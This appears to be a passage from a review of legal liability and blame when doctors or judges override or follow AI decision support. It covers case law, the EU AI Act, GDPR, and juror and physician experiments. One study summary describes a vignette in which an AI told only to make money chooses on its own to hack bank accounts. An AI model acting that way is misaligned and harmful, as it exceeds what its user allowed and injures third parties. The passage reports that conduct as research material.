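The eight scenarios assume that everyone knows the standard treatment. In diagnosis, a court has to judge how the radiologist read the scan and what she did about the flag, rather than just whether she was right, because competent radiologists miss some thin bleeds. In England, under the 1957 case *Bolam*, she is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what she did. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* in 1997 that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

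A radiologist who studies the strip, takes it for calcium and overrides a correct flag has a good defence if other competent radiologists would have read it the same way. If she dismissed the flag without opening it, she probably has no defence if competent radiologists open their flags. The same test applies to a radiologist who abandons a correct reading because of a false flag. She may have acted reasonably if she looked again and found the strip suspicious. Saying only that the software flagged it is a weak defence if competent radiologists check flags for themselves.

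A correct flag can also help the patient prove causation. He has to show that a careful reading would have found the bleed and that treatment would then have helped him. Without the software, the radiologist could argue that nobody would have noticed such a thin strip. That is harder to argue when the file contains an image with the strip outlined.

There was essentially no case law on medical AI in 2019, according to AuntMinnie's account of Price and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has received referrals about doctors alleged to have misused AI. These allegations don't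 settle how a court would treat a clinician who overrode a system or deferred to one. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and not to accept one just because the system produced it.

### The power to override under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, tries to prevent harm, whereas negligence law applies after someone is hurt. The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include much of the diagnostic software that counts as a medical device and many systems used in courts, policing and public benefits. Article 14 of the Act requires these systems to enable their human overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to stop the system safely and to disregard, override or reverse its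 output in any particular situation.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. Article 14 gives the radiologist the power to override but doesn't specify when she should use it. It also requires only that she can stay aware of automation bias, and someone can know about a bias and still have it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Software that questions the user before she decides is one possible way to meet the requirement.

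For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule requires a second person even if the first agrees with the system, whereas Kempt and Nagel would require a second physician only after a disagreement. However, EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do particular harm.

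The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals and public agencies. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that lets its radiologist override the software but allows her ten seconds for each scan has arguably failed to support her. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

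Deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The logs help an investigator establish what the software flagged, but patients often sue after the six-month minimum has passed. The logs also don't have to include the radiologist's own first reading.

Neither article yet applies to the hospital in the head-scan case. An amending law postponed most of the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as policing, justice and essential public services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products such as medical devices. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers must now help their staff acquire that knowledge, but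 no longer have to ensure that they have it.

The AI Act doesn't say who must compensate an injured patient, but Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that it will affect the answer indirectly, because it makes the physician a supervisor and a court may then hold her liable for supervising badly. They imagine a clinic that buys a fast, accurate system and tells its physicians only to review the output. Because reviewing takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. Soon the physicians approve whatever the system produces, and oversight mainly serves to identify someone to hold accountable. The clinic created these conditions, so Article 26 ought to count against it once the article's duties apply.

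### When a score counts as the decision

Under EU data protection law, it matters whether a human really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person gives explicit consent, but they can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

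Decision support can fall under Article 22 even when a human has the final say. The Court of Justice of the EU established this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said that it merely advised lenders, who made the decisions.

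The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA, the agency that calculated it, could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

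Under the SCHUFA judgment, giving a human the final say isn't enough to show that the human made the decision. A loan officer who almost always followed SCHUFA's score would rate close to 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility. But the measure wouldn't settle the legal question, because an officer who reached the same answers without using SCHUFA's score would also rate low.

It is less clear how the judgment applies to a hospital. SCHUFA was a separate company, while a radiologist reads the image herself and might use software only as a second reader. If she signs whatever the software produces, a patient could argue that its output was the real decision. In February 2025, the same court held in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure used their data, and that a complex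 formula alone is not enough. White & Case note that the EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in July 2026.

*State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, is the best-known US ruling on judges' use of risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the trial judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the sentence was unfair because he couldn't challenge the score while the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

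The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of the method and doubts about how it treats minority groups.

Requiring judges to give reasons independent of the score gives an appeal court something to review. But a judge who has already seen the score can find reasons to match it, just as a physician can construct a diagnosis to fit the software's output. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, but no one could test that. The case also didn't involve a disagreement, since the score and the judge's other reasons supported the same sentence.

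In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and families claim that the US insurer used a program called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those about breach of contract to proceed, partly because the insurer's documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case differs from the usual disagreement in a hospital because the doctors who treated these patients could not override the insurer.

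### Independent review in the United States

Faruq and Deoras set out four criteria for exempting software from the FDA's device rules. Independent review is the most relevant one when the software and a professional disagree. It is meant to ensure that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient. To meet this criterion, the developer has to tell her enough about the software's data, method and supporting evidence for her to reach her own view.

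The criterion determines whether software is a medical device, not who is liable for a mistake, but it may still matter in a lawsuit. If a developer claims that physicians can review the basis of every recommendation, the patient's lawyer can argue that the physician should have found the error. The physician's lawyer can answer that she had no time to review it. Software that meets all four criteria reaches hospitals without an FDA review of its accuracy, so the physician's check may be the main safeguard.

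The FDA regulates the head-scan software as a device, but that rarely protects the developer from lawsuits. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest form of review, blocks many claims under state law. But most AI devices enter the market by an easier route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In 1996, the court let claims proceed over a pacemaker that had taken this route.

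According to Galatzan (2026), in *Closing the Solidarity Gap Requires Closing the Accountability Gap for Patient-Facing AI*, accountability in the US still depends in practice mainly on the clinician's licence. The commentary adds that state medical and nursing boards give clinicians little guidance on what to do when a recommendation conflicts with their judgement. Hospitals increasingly decide whether to adopt the software, while liability remains largely with individuals.

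### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that clinicians risk absorbing legal liability for a system's errors without having much control over the system. In the paper's example, software recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and the recommendation may make her doubt her own assessment. Under guidance from the health service in England, a professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

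A patient in England would have reason to sue the clinician before the developer. A claim against the developer under product liability law requires the patient to find and prove a defect, which takes costly expert evidence when the software is opaque. The relevant law dates from 1987 and doesn't appear to cover software that comes without hardware. Courts applying it also judge a product as it was when the company supplied it, so a later update doesn't count. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and her employer is also liable for her negligence, so the patient can sue a defendant with the money to pay.

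If the clinician loses, she may ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but she faces the same difficulty in proving that the developer was liable, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims. Courts in the United States have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to healthcare software, partly on the grounds that it only makes recommendations and a physician decides, so the physician's final say protects the developer. Lawton and colleagues add that developers can often get a product to market faster and more cheaply if they present it as support for a clinician rather than a diagnostic tool.

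*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on a project in which clinicians held staged consultations with actors playing patients, using different kinds of simulated decision support. Both the clinicians and the actors worried about disagreements between the clinician and the tool, and everyone agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This belief may lead clinicians to turn the software off, though it isn't evidence of how courts will rule.

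The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined a related term, the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if that human had little control. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives apply the idea to medicine. They cite an IBM consultant who said that Watson, the company's system for recommending cancer treatments, didn't make decisions about what a doctor should do. That description leaves the doctor to take the blame if a recommendation is wrong.

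A liability sink concerns legal liability, while a moral crumple zone concerns blame, so one can exist without the other. Even if a hospital pays all the damages, its radiologist may still face a disciplinary hearing and hostile press coverage. Both terms also imply that the person bears more than her fair share. They fit a radiologist who accepted a system's incorrect flag because the hospital gave her no time to check it, but not one who had time to open a correct flag and didn't, even though she was the person closest to the error.

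### One answerable clinician or shared liability

Smith and colleagues consider the argument that the clinician in charge should be solely responsible. Her job is to collect information from colleagues, tests and computers, judge how good it is and decide what to do. If she acts on bad advice, she has failed at that job. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper by a surgical society, describes the surgeon as the clear owner of decisions in current practice. Patients also benefit from knowing whom to ask, because when several people share responsibility, each may assume that another will explain what happened.

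Smith and colleagues reply that the argument works only if the clinician can recognise bad advice. She can't question an opaque system as she could a colleague, and hospitals buy these systems because they find things that clinicians can't. If she rejects a recommendation because it looks wrong, she may be rejecting a finding she needed the software to detect. Smith and colleagues therefore want developers to share the responsibility, which would also give developers a stronger incentive to make their products safe. They argue that liability matters to clinicians even though employers usually pay, since a lawsuit can still damage a clinician's career and health.

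This reply is strongest when the clinician wrongly follows the system. When she wrongly overrides it, the developer's system gave the correct answer, and there is no obvious reason to hold the developer liable for her mistake. The exception is a developer or hospital that made the override more likely, for instance by choosing a setting that produced too many false flags.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes some way towards sharing liability. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, with or without hardware, and covers defects from updates or continued learning while the manufacturer controls the product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume that the product was defective or caused the injury,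 provided the patient shows that this is likely.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the patient because someone else contributed to the injury. If a defective program raises a false flag and the radiologist carelessly accepts it, the patient can recover the full amount from the manufacturer. But not every false flag is a defect. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a manufacturer that accurately stated its error rate could argue that nobody was entitled to expect fewer errors. If that argument succeeded, the patient might have a claim only against the radiologist or the hospital, or no claim at all if both were careful. The directive doesn't apply in England, where Lawton and colleagues call for similar reforms.

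Other proposals would make it less important to establish fault. Smith and Fotheringham, whom Lawton and colleagues discuss, suggest that clinicians and developers pay into an insurance pool that compensates patients for harm involving AI. Patients could then receive money without proving a defect, but a developer would have little reason to improve a poor product unless its premiums reflected the harm the product caused.

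In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) argue that hospitals should be broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, partly because the same software can perform well in one hospital and badly in another. A hospital can compare the software's output with what later happened to patients, and then change its settings or stop using it, while a single radiologist sees too few cases to detect the problem. Price and Cohen's proposal depends on hospitals having access to the information they need, which may require developers to disclose what they now keep secret.

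Hospital liability would also cover both kinds of error, since the hospital would pay whether its radiologist negligently yielded to the system or negligently overrode it. A single clinician could still be answerable for the decision. The radiologist could have to explain to the patient why she took the strip for calcium, and her regulator could discipline her if she never looked.

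## Experiments on whom jurors and the public blame

In a US malpractice trial, jurors usually decide whether a clinician met the standard of care. Few cases about medical AI have reached a jury, and most malpractice claims settle out of court. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to read invented cases and judge them as jurors would. This lets them change what the software found while keeping the patient's injury and the radiologist's report the same.

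### A missed bleed with and without a flag

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues ran the most direct test, which the journal NEJM AI published in 2025. Their 1,334 participants, all US adults, read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682). Each participant read one of five versions of the case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who answered no and so sided with the patient:

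| What participants read about the software | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50% | 63.5% |
| It missed the abnormality too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreement between the software and the expert raised the share of participants who sided with the patient from 50%, when both had missed the bleed, to 72.9%, when the software had flagged it and the expert had missed it.

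Overriding a correct flag also looked worse than missing the bleed without any software, by about 17 percentage points. With about 130 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 points. The software's agreement brought no clear benefit, since the difference between 50% and 56.3% could easily be due to chance.

A juror could reasonably count the flag against the radiologist, because it suggests that the bleed was detectable and it was a warning to look again. But jurors knew the flag was correct, which the radiologist did not know when she signed the report.

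### Telling jurors how often the software is wrong

The *false discovery rate* is the share of the software's flags that are false, and the *false omission rate* is the share of its all-clears that are wrong. In the bleed case, telling participants that half of all flags were false cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, which is no worse for the radiologist than having no software. When the software had missed the bleed too, telling participants that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong cut the share from 50% to 34%. In the cancer case, telling participants the error rates lowered the shares by only 6 or 7 points, which could be chance in groups of this size.

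Both rates helped the radiologist, which is odd because one makes the software look unreliable and the other makes it look reliable. Bernstein's team suggests that hearing about any software errors may make jurors more forgiving of human errors. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein adds that people often think of AI as magic and expect it to get everything right.

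Participants may instead have weighed the numbers. Frequent false alarms make a flag easier to doubt, and a low false omission rate makes it more reasonable to trust an all-clear. The experiment tested only one value of each rate, so its results are consistent with either explanation. If jurors do weigh the numbers, a radiologist who dismissed a flag from software with very few false alarms might be better off if the jurors never heard the false alarm rate.

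A false discovery rate of 50% is also a weaker excuse than participants seem to have thought. The invented system in the earlier worked example had the same rate, but a further check was still justified when it flagged a patient the expert had cleared. At that rate, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the flag, but not to sign the report without checking further.

### One reading or two

In a follow-up experiment, the same team kept the AI's correct flag but changed what the radiologist did. The 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The software flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed much worse, and suffered irreversible brain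 damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the software's output. In the other, she read it first without the software and then again with it. When she read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she read it twice.

In the first experiment, the figures were 73% for a correct flag and 56% for no software. Reading the scan twice therefore seems to remove most or all of the penalty for overriding the flag, although this comparison is between two separate groups of participants.

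Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers didn't study the reasons for the difference. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort, or concluded that a bleed she missed twice must have been hard to see. The order may also have mattered, because a radiologist who sees the flag before forming her own judgement may seem to have ignored a warning. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the second version added both an extra reading and an independent first answer. Testing a version with two readings after the flag would help separate them.

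Some of these explanations would justify blaming her less. A careful second reading means that she took the warning seriously. But participants who knew only that she had read the scan twice couldn't tell whether she had reread it carefully or just glanced at it as a formality. And if she made the same mistake twice for the same reason, the second reading is little evidence of how hard the bleed was to see.

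In an interview with the trade publication AJMC (2026), Bernstein describes reading twice as a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability. According to a news article in AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would also protect a radiologist when the software misses the abnormality. Radiologists at a hospital that keeps single readings have a reason to accept flags they don't believe. Baird told Penn State Health News that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

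### Wrongly yielding compared with wrongly overriding

Neither of these experiments includes a radiologist who gives up a correct answer because the software disagrees. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, tested a similar case with 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates. Each participant read about a doctor whose decision turned out badly and who had either agreed with a computer aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or not used one. Participants found him less at fault if he had agreed with the aid or followed it than if he had used none. They found him about as much at fault for defying it as for not using one. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but they predicted the undergraduates' answers accurately.

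In both Bernstein's study and Pezzo and Pezzo's, participants judged a doctor who went against the software more harshly than one who agreed with it. Bernstein's participants penalised doctors for overriding the software and gave them no clear credit for agreeing with it, while Pezzo and Pezzo's credited doctors who agreed and didn't penalise those who overrode it. People may expect more of medical software than they did in 2006, but the cases also differed, so we can't tell from these studies why the results differed.

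Tobia and colleagues compared accepting a system's treatment recommendation with overriding it. They used the ovarian cancer case from Price and colleagues, with a standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks and a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the advice was bad if the doctor had accepted it and good if the doctor had rejected it. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 to what extent a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people after exclusions.

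In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 members of the US public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. Higher ratings mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

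| Recommendation and response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts a nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects a nonstandard dose, gives the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejects the standard dose, gives a nonstandard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

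(The 2026 paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In the later results, every group gave its lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected a recommendation for standard care and gave a different treatment. That decision was also rated lowest in the earlier results. But the gap between accepting and rejecting a standard recommendation was much smaller in the newer US sample, down from 1.9 points to about 0.7.

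The results for nonstandard recommendations conflict with Price and colleagues' view that giving the standard dose protects a doctor whatever the software recommends. In 2020, participants rated the doctor who accepted a nonstandard recommendation slightly higher than the one who rejected it and gave the standard dose. In 2023, the US ratings for these two doctors were close.

Tacconelli and colleagues call those two ratings statistically equivalent in all three of their samples. Their test is generous, because it counts any difference smaller than half a standard deviation (about 0.8 points for the US public) as equivalent. The 0.54-point difference in the 2020 data was statistically significant, but it also passed a test with that limit. So the later study does not rule out a modest preference either way.

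The German physicians were more lenient than the US public, by about 0.7 points on average. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, like the public, considered both the standard of care and the software's advice. But the physicians' ratings didn't clearly show that the effect of rejecting the advice depended on which dose the software had recommended. A simpler interpretation is that the physicians preferred doctors who accepted the advice.

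Both studies suggest that fear of lawsuits needn't stop doctors from following software's advice. However, every version of the case included software, so the ratings don't show whether a doctor is safer from lawsuits with it or without it.

*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008) reports the most realistic of these experiments, which is also one of the oldest. Jurors watched a filmed malpractice trial about suspected appendicitis. According to a conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), the team sent 1,000 adults eligible for jury service a DVD with one of eight versions of the trial. In some versions the doctor used the Alvarado score, a checklist that gives points for signs of appendicitis.

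Jurors were more likely to side with a doctor who operated on a patient with many symptoms or did not operate on one with few. Whether the doctor used the score made no difference to the verdict. But among doctors found liable, jurors had harsher attitudes toward those who had defied the score than toward those who had followed it.

This result differs from Bernstein's, where the software's output changed the verdict. One possible reason is that jurors could judge the appendicitis case from the symptoms, so the score added little. But few jurors can read a brain scan, so a correct flag may be their clearest evidence that the radiologist should have seen something.

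### From a vignette to a verdict

A vignette, or short written case, can show that one fact changes people's judgements, but it is less reliable for predicting how often real patients would win. At a trial, each side would call an expert to say whether a competent radiologist could have missed the bleed, and lawyers would argue about the error rates. The patient's lawyer might respond to the 50% false discovery rate by pointing out that a second scan would have shown whether there was a bleed.

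Most of these experiments leave out the discussion that real jurors have before they reach a verdict. Discussion could increase or reduce the differences found when people judge a case alone. Suppose a court picked 12 jurors at random from people like Bernstein's participants, and the jury always adopted the view of its initial majority. A majority would start on the patient's side in about 56% of juries if the radiologist had used no software, and in about 92% if she had overridden a correct flag. The difference between the two scenarios would grow from 17 points among individuals to 36 points among juries. But if expert testimony persuaded most jurors that the bleed was too faint to see, the difference might disappear.

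Even if these experiments predicted verdicts accurately, they wouldn't show who deserves blame. Participants who learned the software's false discovery rate (the share of its positive findings that are wrong) judged the radiologist more leniently than those who didn't, though her conduct was the same in both versions. The blame she deserves can depend on whether she knew the rate when she signed the report, but not on whether jurors later learn it.

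### Judges who follow or reject a score

The penalty for overriding software may be specific to medicine. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) used a case in which a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both first recommend either probation or prison.

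In two US samples totalling about 2,800 people, participants blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm was involved, whether or not the judge had followed it. Following a wrong recommendation added blame equal to 9% of the scale, and overriding a correct one added 6%, but the two increases were not distinguishable. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. In a further sample, Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between a judge who had an algorithm and one who decided alone.

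That average may hide opposite reactions. Participants with more trust in experts tended to blame the judge more for overriding the algorithm, and those with less trust blamed the judge less. Some participants also assigned more blame to a judge who followed the algorithm because they thought the judge had abandoned the duty to use independent judgement. People may expect independent judgement more from judges than from radiologists. Another difference is that the bleed was already on the scan, whereas nobody could have known for certain what the driver would do.

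An earlier experiment shows why the meaning of "responsible" matters. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), 200 participants considered bail decisions in which a judge had taken advice from either a program or another judge. They rated the adviser on eight notions of responsibility: having a task, an obligation to oversee it, the authority and the skill to do it, a duty to justify the advice, being a cause of the result, deserving blame or praise, and owing compensation.

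Participants attributed more responsibility for the task, authority, skill and obligation to the human adviser than to the program. They assigned similar amounts of causal responsibility, blame and liability to both. They rated the duty to justify the advice highest for both, and only slightly lower for the program than for the human. So people may blame a program when things go wrong and expect it to justify its advice, even if they do not regard it as being in charge.

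Lima and colleagues asked only about the adviser, so their results don't show how much blame the judge would get. The court data behind the cases didn't include the real judges' decisions, so the judge followed the advice in every vignette. The experiment therefore can't show whether a program gets less blame when a judge rejects its advice.

### Sharing blame with the software and its developer

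People who follow advice seem to be held slightly more responsible when it comes from software than when it comes from a human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people divided responsibility between an adviser and a decision-maker. When the decision-maker followed advice to be selfish, the average score for the adviser's share was 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI, a tiny difference. When the decision-maker defied advice to be generous, the type of adviser made no difference.

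*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that participants held a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome if the person's teammate was an AI than if it was another human. The paper proposes that the difference depends on how much autonomy people think the AI has.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much autonomy the AI had. Participants read about a user and an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and rated the blame each deserved from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, blame averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked it only to make money and it chose hacking by itself, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

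In another version of the experiment, which is closer to decision support, the AI told a person what to do and the person did it. Participants considered the person the greater cause of the harm, even when the person did the same thing the AI had done in the original version. This suggests that people will see a radiologist who defers to an AI's incorrect flag as the main cause of the error, but the comparison is loose because someone who hacks a bank on instruction knows it is wrong, while the radiologist believes she is helping her patient.

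Carro and Lagnado also found that adding a developer to the story made participants see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. In Bernstein's experiments, participants could only find for or against the radiologist. Some might have blamed her less if they could also have held the developer or the hospital liable.

Courts don't let jurors assign fault to software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes instead. They gave 199 US participants two cases each, from a set that included a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan and a loss of data. At first, participants could divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

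Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user or the victim rather than the company in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues counted. If malpractice jurors do the same, they could give a radiologist blame that they would rather have given to the software. However, none of the cases involved a missed diagnosis, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how much blame that would be.

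## Experiments on how experts decide and how responsible they feel

A hospital that holds its radiologists responsible for every report usually hopes this will make them careful. For that to work, the rule has to make radiologists feel responsible, and feeling responsible has to improve their decisions. Studies of mock jurors can't test either step, because the jurors judge an error that someone else has already made. Other researchers have had participants make the decisions themselves, but most measured either how responsible participants felt or how well they decided, not both.

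### Four statements about who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied what physicians read about responsibility and then counted their correct diagnoses. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform, which randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Nine physicians failed attention checks, which left 96, or 24 in each group.

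Each physician diagnosed ten patients from short written cases, half easy and half difficult, that Liu and Wu had adapted from China's medical licensing examination. The physician gave a first diagnosis and rated her confidence in it. She then saw a diagnosis and rationale from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, she could keep her own or change it; otherwise, she went on to the next case.

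The groups differed in what they read about responsibility. In Liu and Wu's "dynamic responsibility" group, a prompt appeared when the physician's diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Group | What physicians read | Final accuracy | Calibration (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | The clinician alone is responsible for the final diagnosis | 0.596 | 0.193 |
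| Equal responsibility | The clinician and the AI share responsibility equally | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | After a disagreement: verify the information and take responsibility for the decision | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Physicians who received the disagreement prompt got about 1.25 more cases right out of ten than the control group. The groups were small, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 cases. Equal responsibility lowered the number of correct diagnoses by about one in ten cases, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and full responsibility had almost no effect.

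Liu and Wu infer from this last result that liability pressure alone may not be enough to overcome physicians' biases, but nobody in the experiment faced any liability. The physicians in the full-responsibility group only read a statement that most of them probably believed already. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants strongly agreed that medical responsibility could not pass to a language model. If the Chinese physicians thought the same, the control group also considered itself fully responsible.

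### What the calibration score measures

*Calibration* is how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Liu and Wu measured it by rescaling each seven-point confidence rating to run from 0 to 1 and taking the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. The disagreement prompt improved calibration compared with the control group, and equal responsibility made it much worse. The small difference for full responsibility could be due to chance.

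A good score probably does not show that physicians knew when they were wrong. The score probably compares each physician's average confidence with her share of correct diagnoses. A physician who is 0.7 confident in every case and gets seven out of ten right would then have a perfect score of 0, even if she has no idea which three are wrong, and she would need to know that to yield to the AI in the right cases. Liu and Wu are unlikely to have taken the difference case by case, counting a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Physicians with the prompt got 28% of their cases wrong, so to average 0.040 that way, they would have needed complete confidence in every correct diagnosis and an average confidence below 2 out of 7 in the wrong ones, which they had nonetheless chosen to submit.

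If nearly all the physicians were overconfident, we can estimate their average confidence by adding the calibration score to the accuracy. This gives about 0.74 for the control group, 0.79 for full responsibility, 0.88 for equal responsibility and 0.76 for the prompt group. On these estimates, the prompt improved calibration mainly by making physicians more accurate, since their confidence barely changed. The equal responsibility result is more worrying because those physicians were the most confident and the least accurate.

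### What the disagreement prompt may have changed

Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who shared responsibility equally may have left part of the thinking to the AI, and that a reminder at the moment of disagreement encourages physicians to check more carefully. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. Their closest measure was how much of the credit physicians claimed for the diagnoses. The equal-responsibility and prompt groups both claimed less than the other groups, even though one was the least accurate and the other the most accurate.

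Those two groups also agreed with the AI more and changed more of their diagnoses, so the prompt did not work by making physicians defend their first answers. It may have helped them judge better when to follow the AI, but we can't check this because the paper doesn't report how accurate GPT-5.2's advice was. If the advice was mostly correct, physicians in the equal-responsibility group should have gained by changing their answers more often, unless their first diagnoses were worse than the control group's. The groups' first diagnoses did not differ significantly in accuracy, but with only 24 physicians in each group, a difference of nearly one case in ten could have gone undetected.

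The prompt also combined a statement about responsibility with an instruction to verify the information. Physicians may have reread the case simply because of the instruction. If so, "please check again" might have worked just as well. They also knew which arrangement applied to them, and those who read the prompt could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see.

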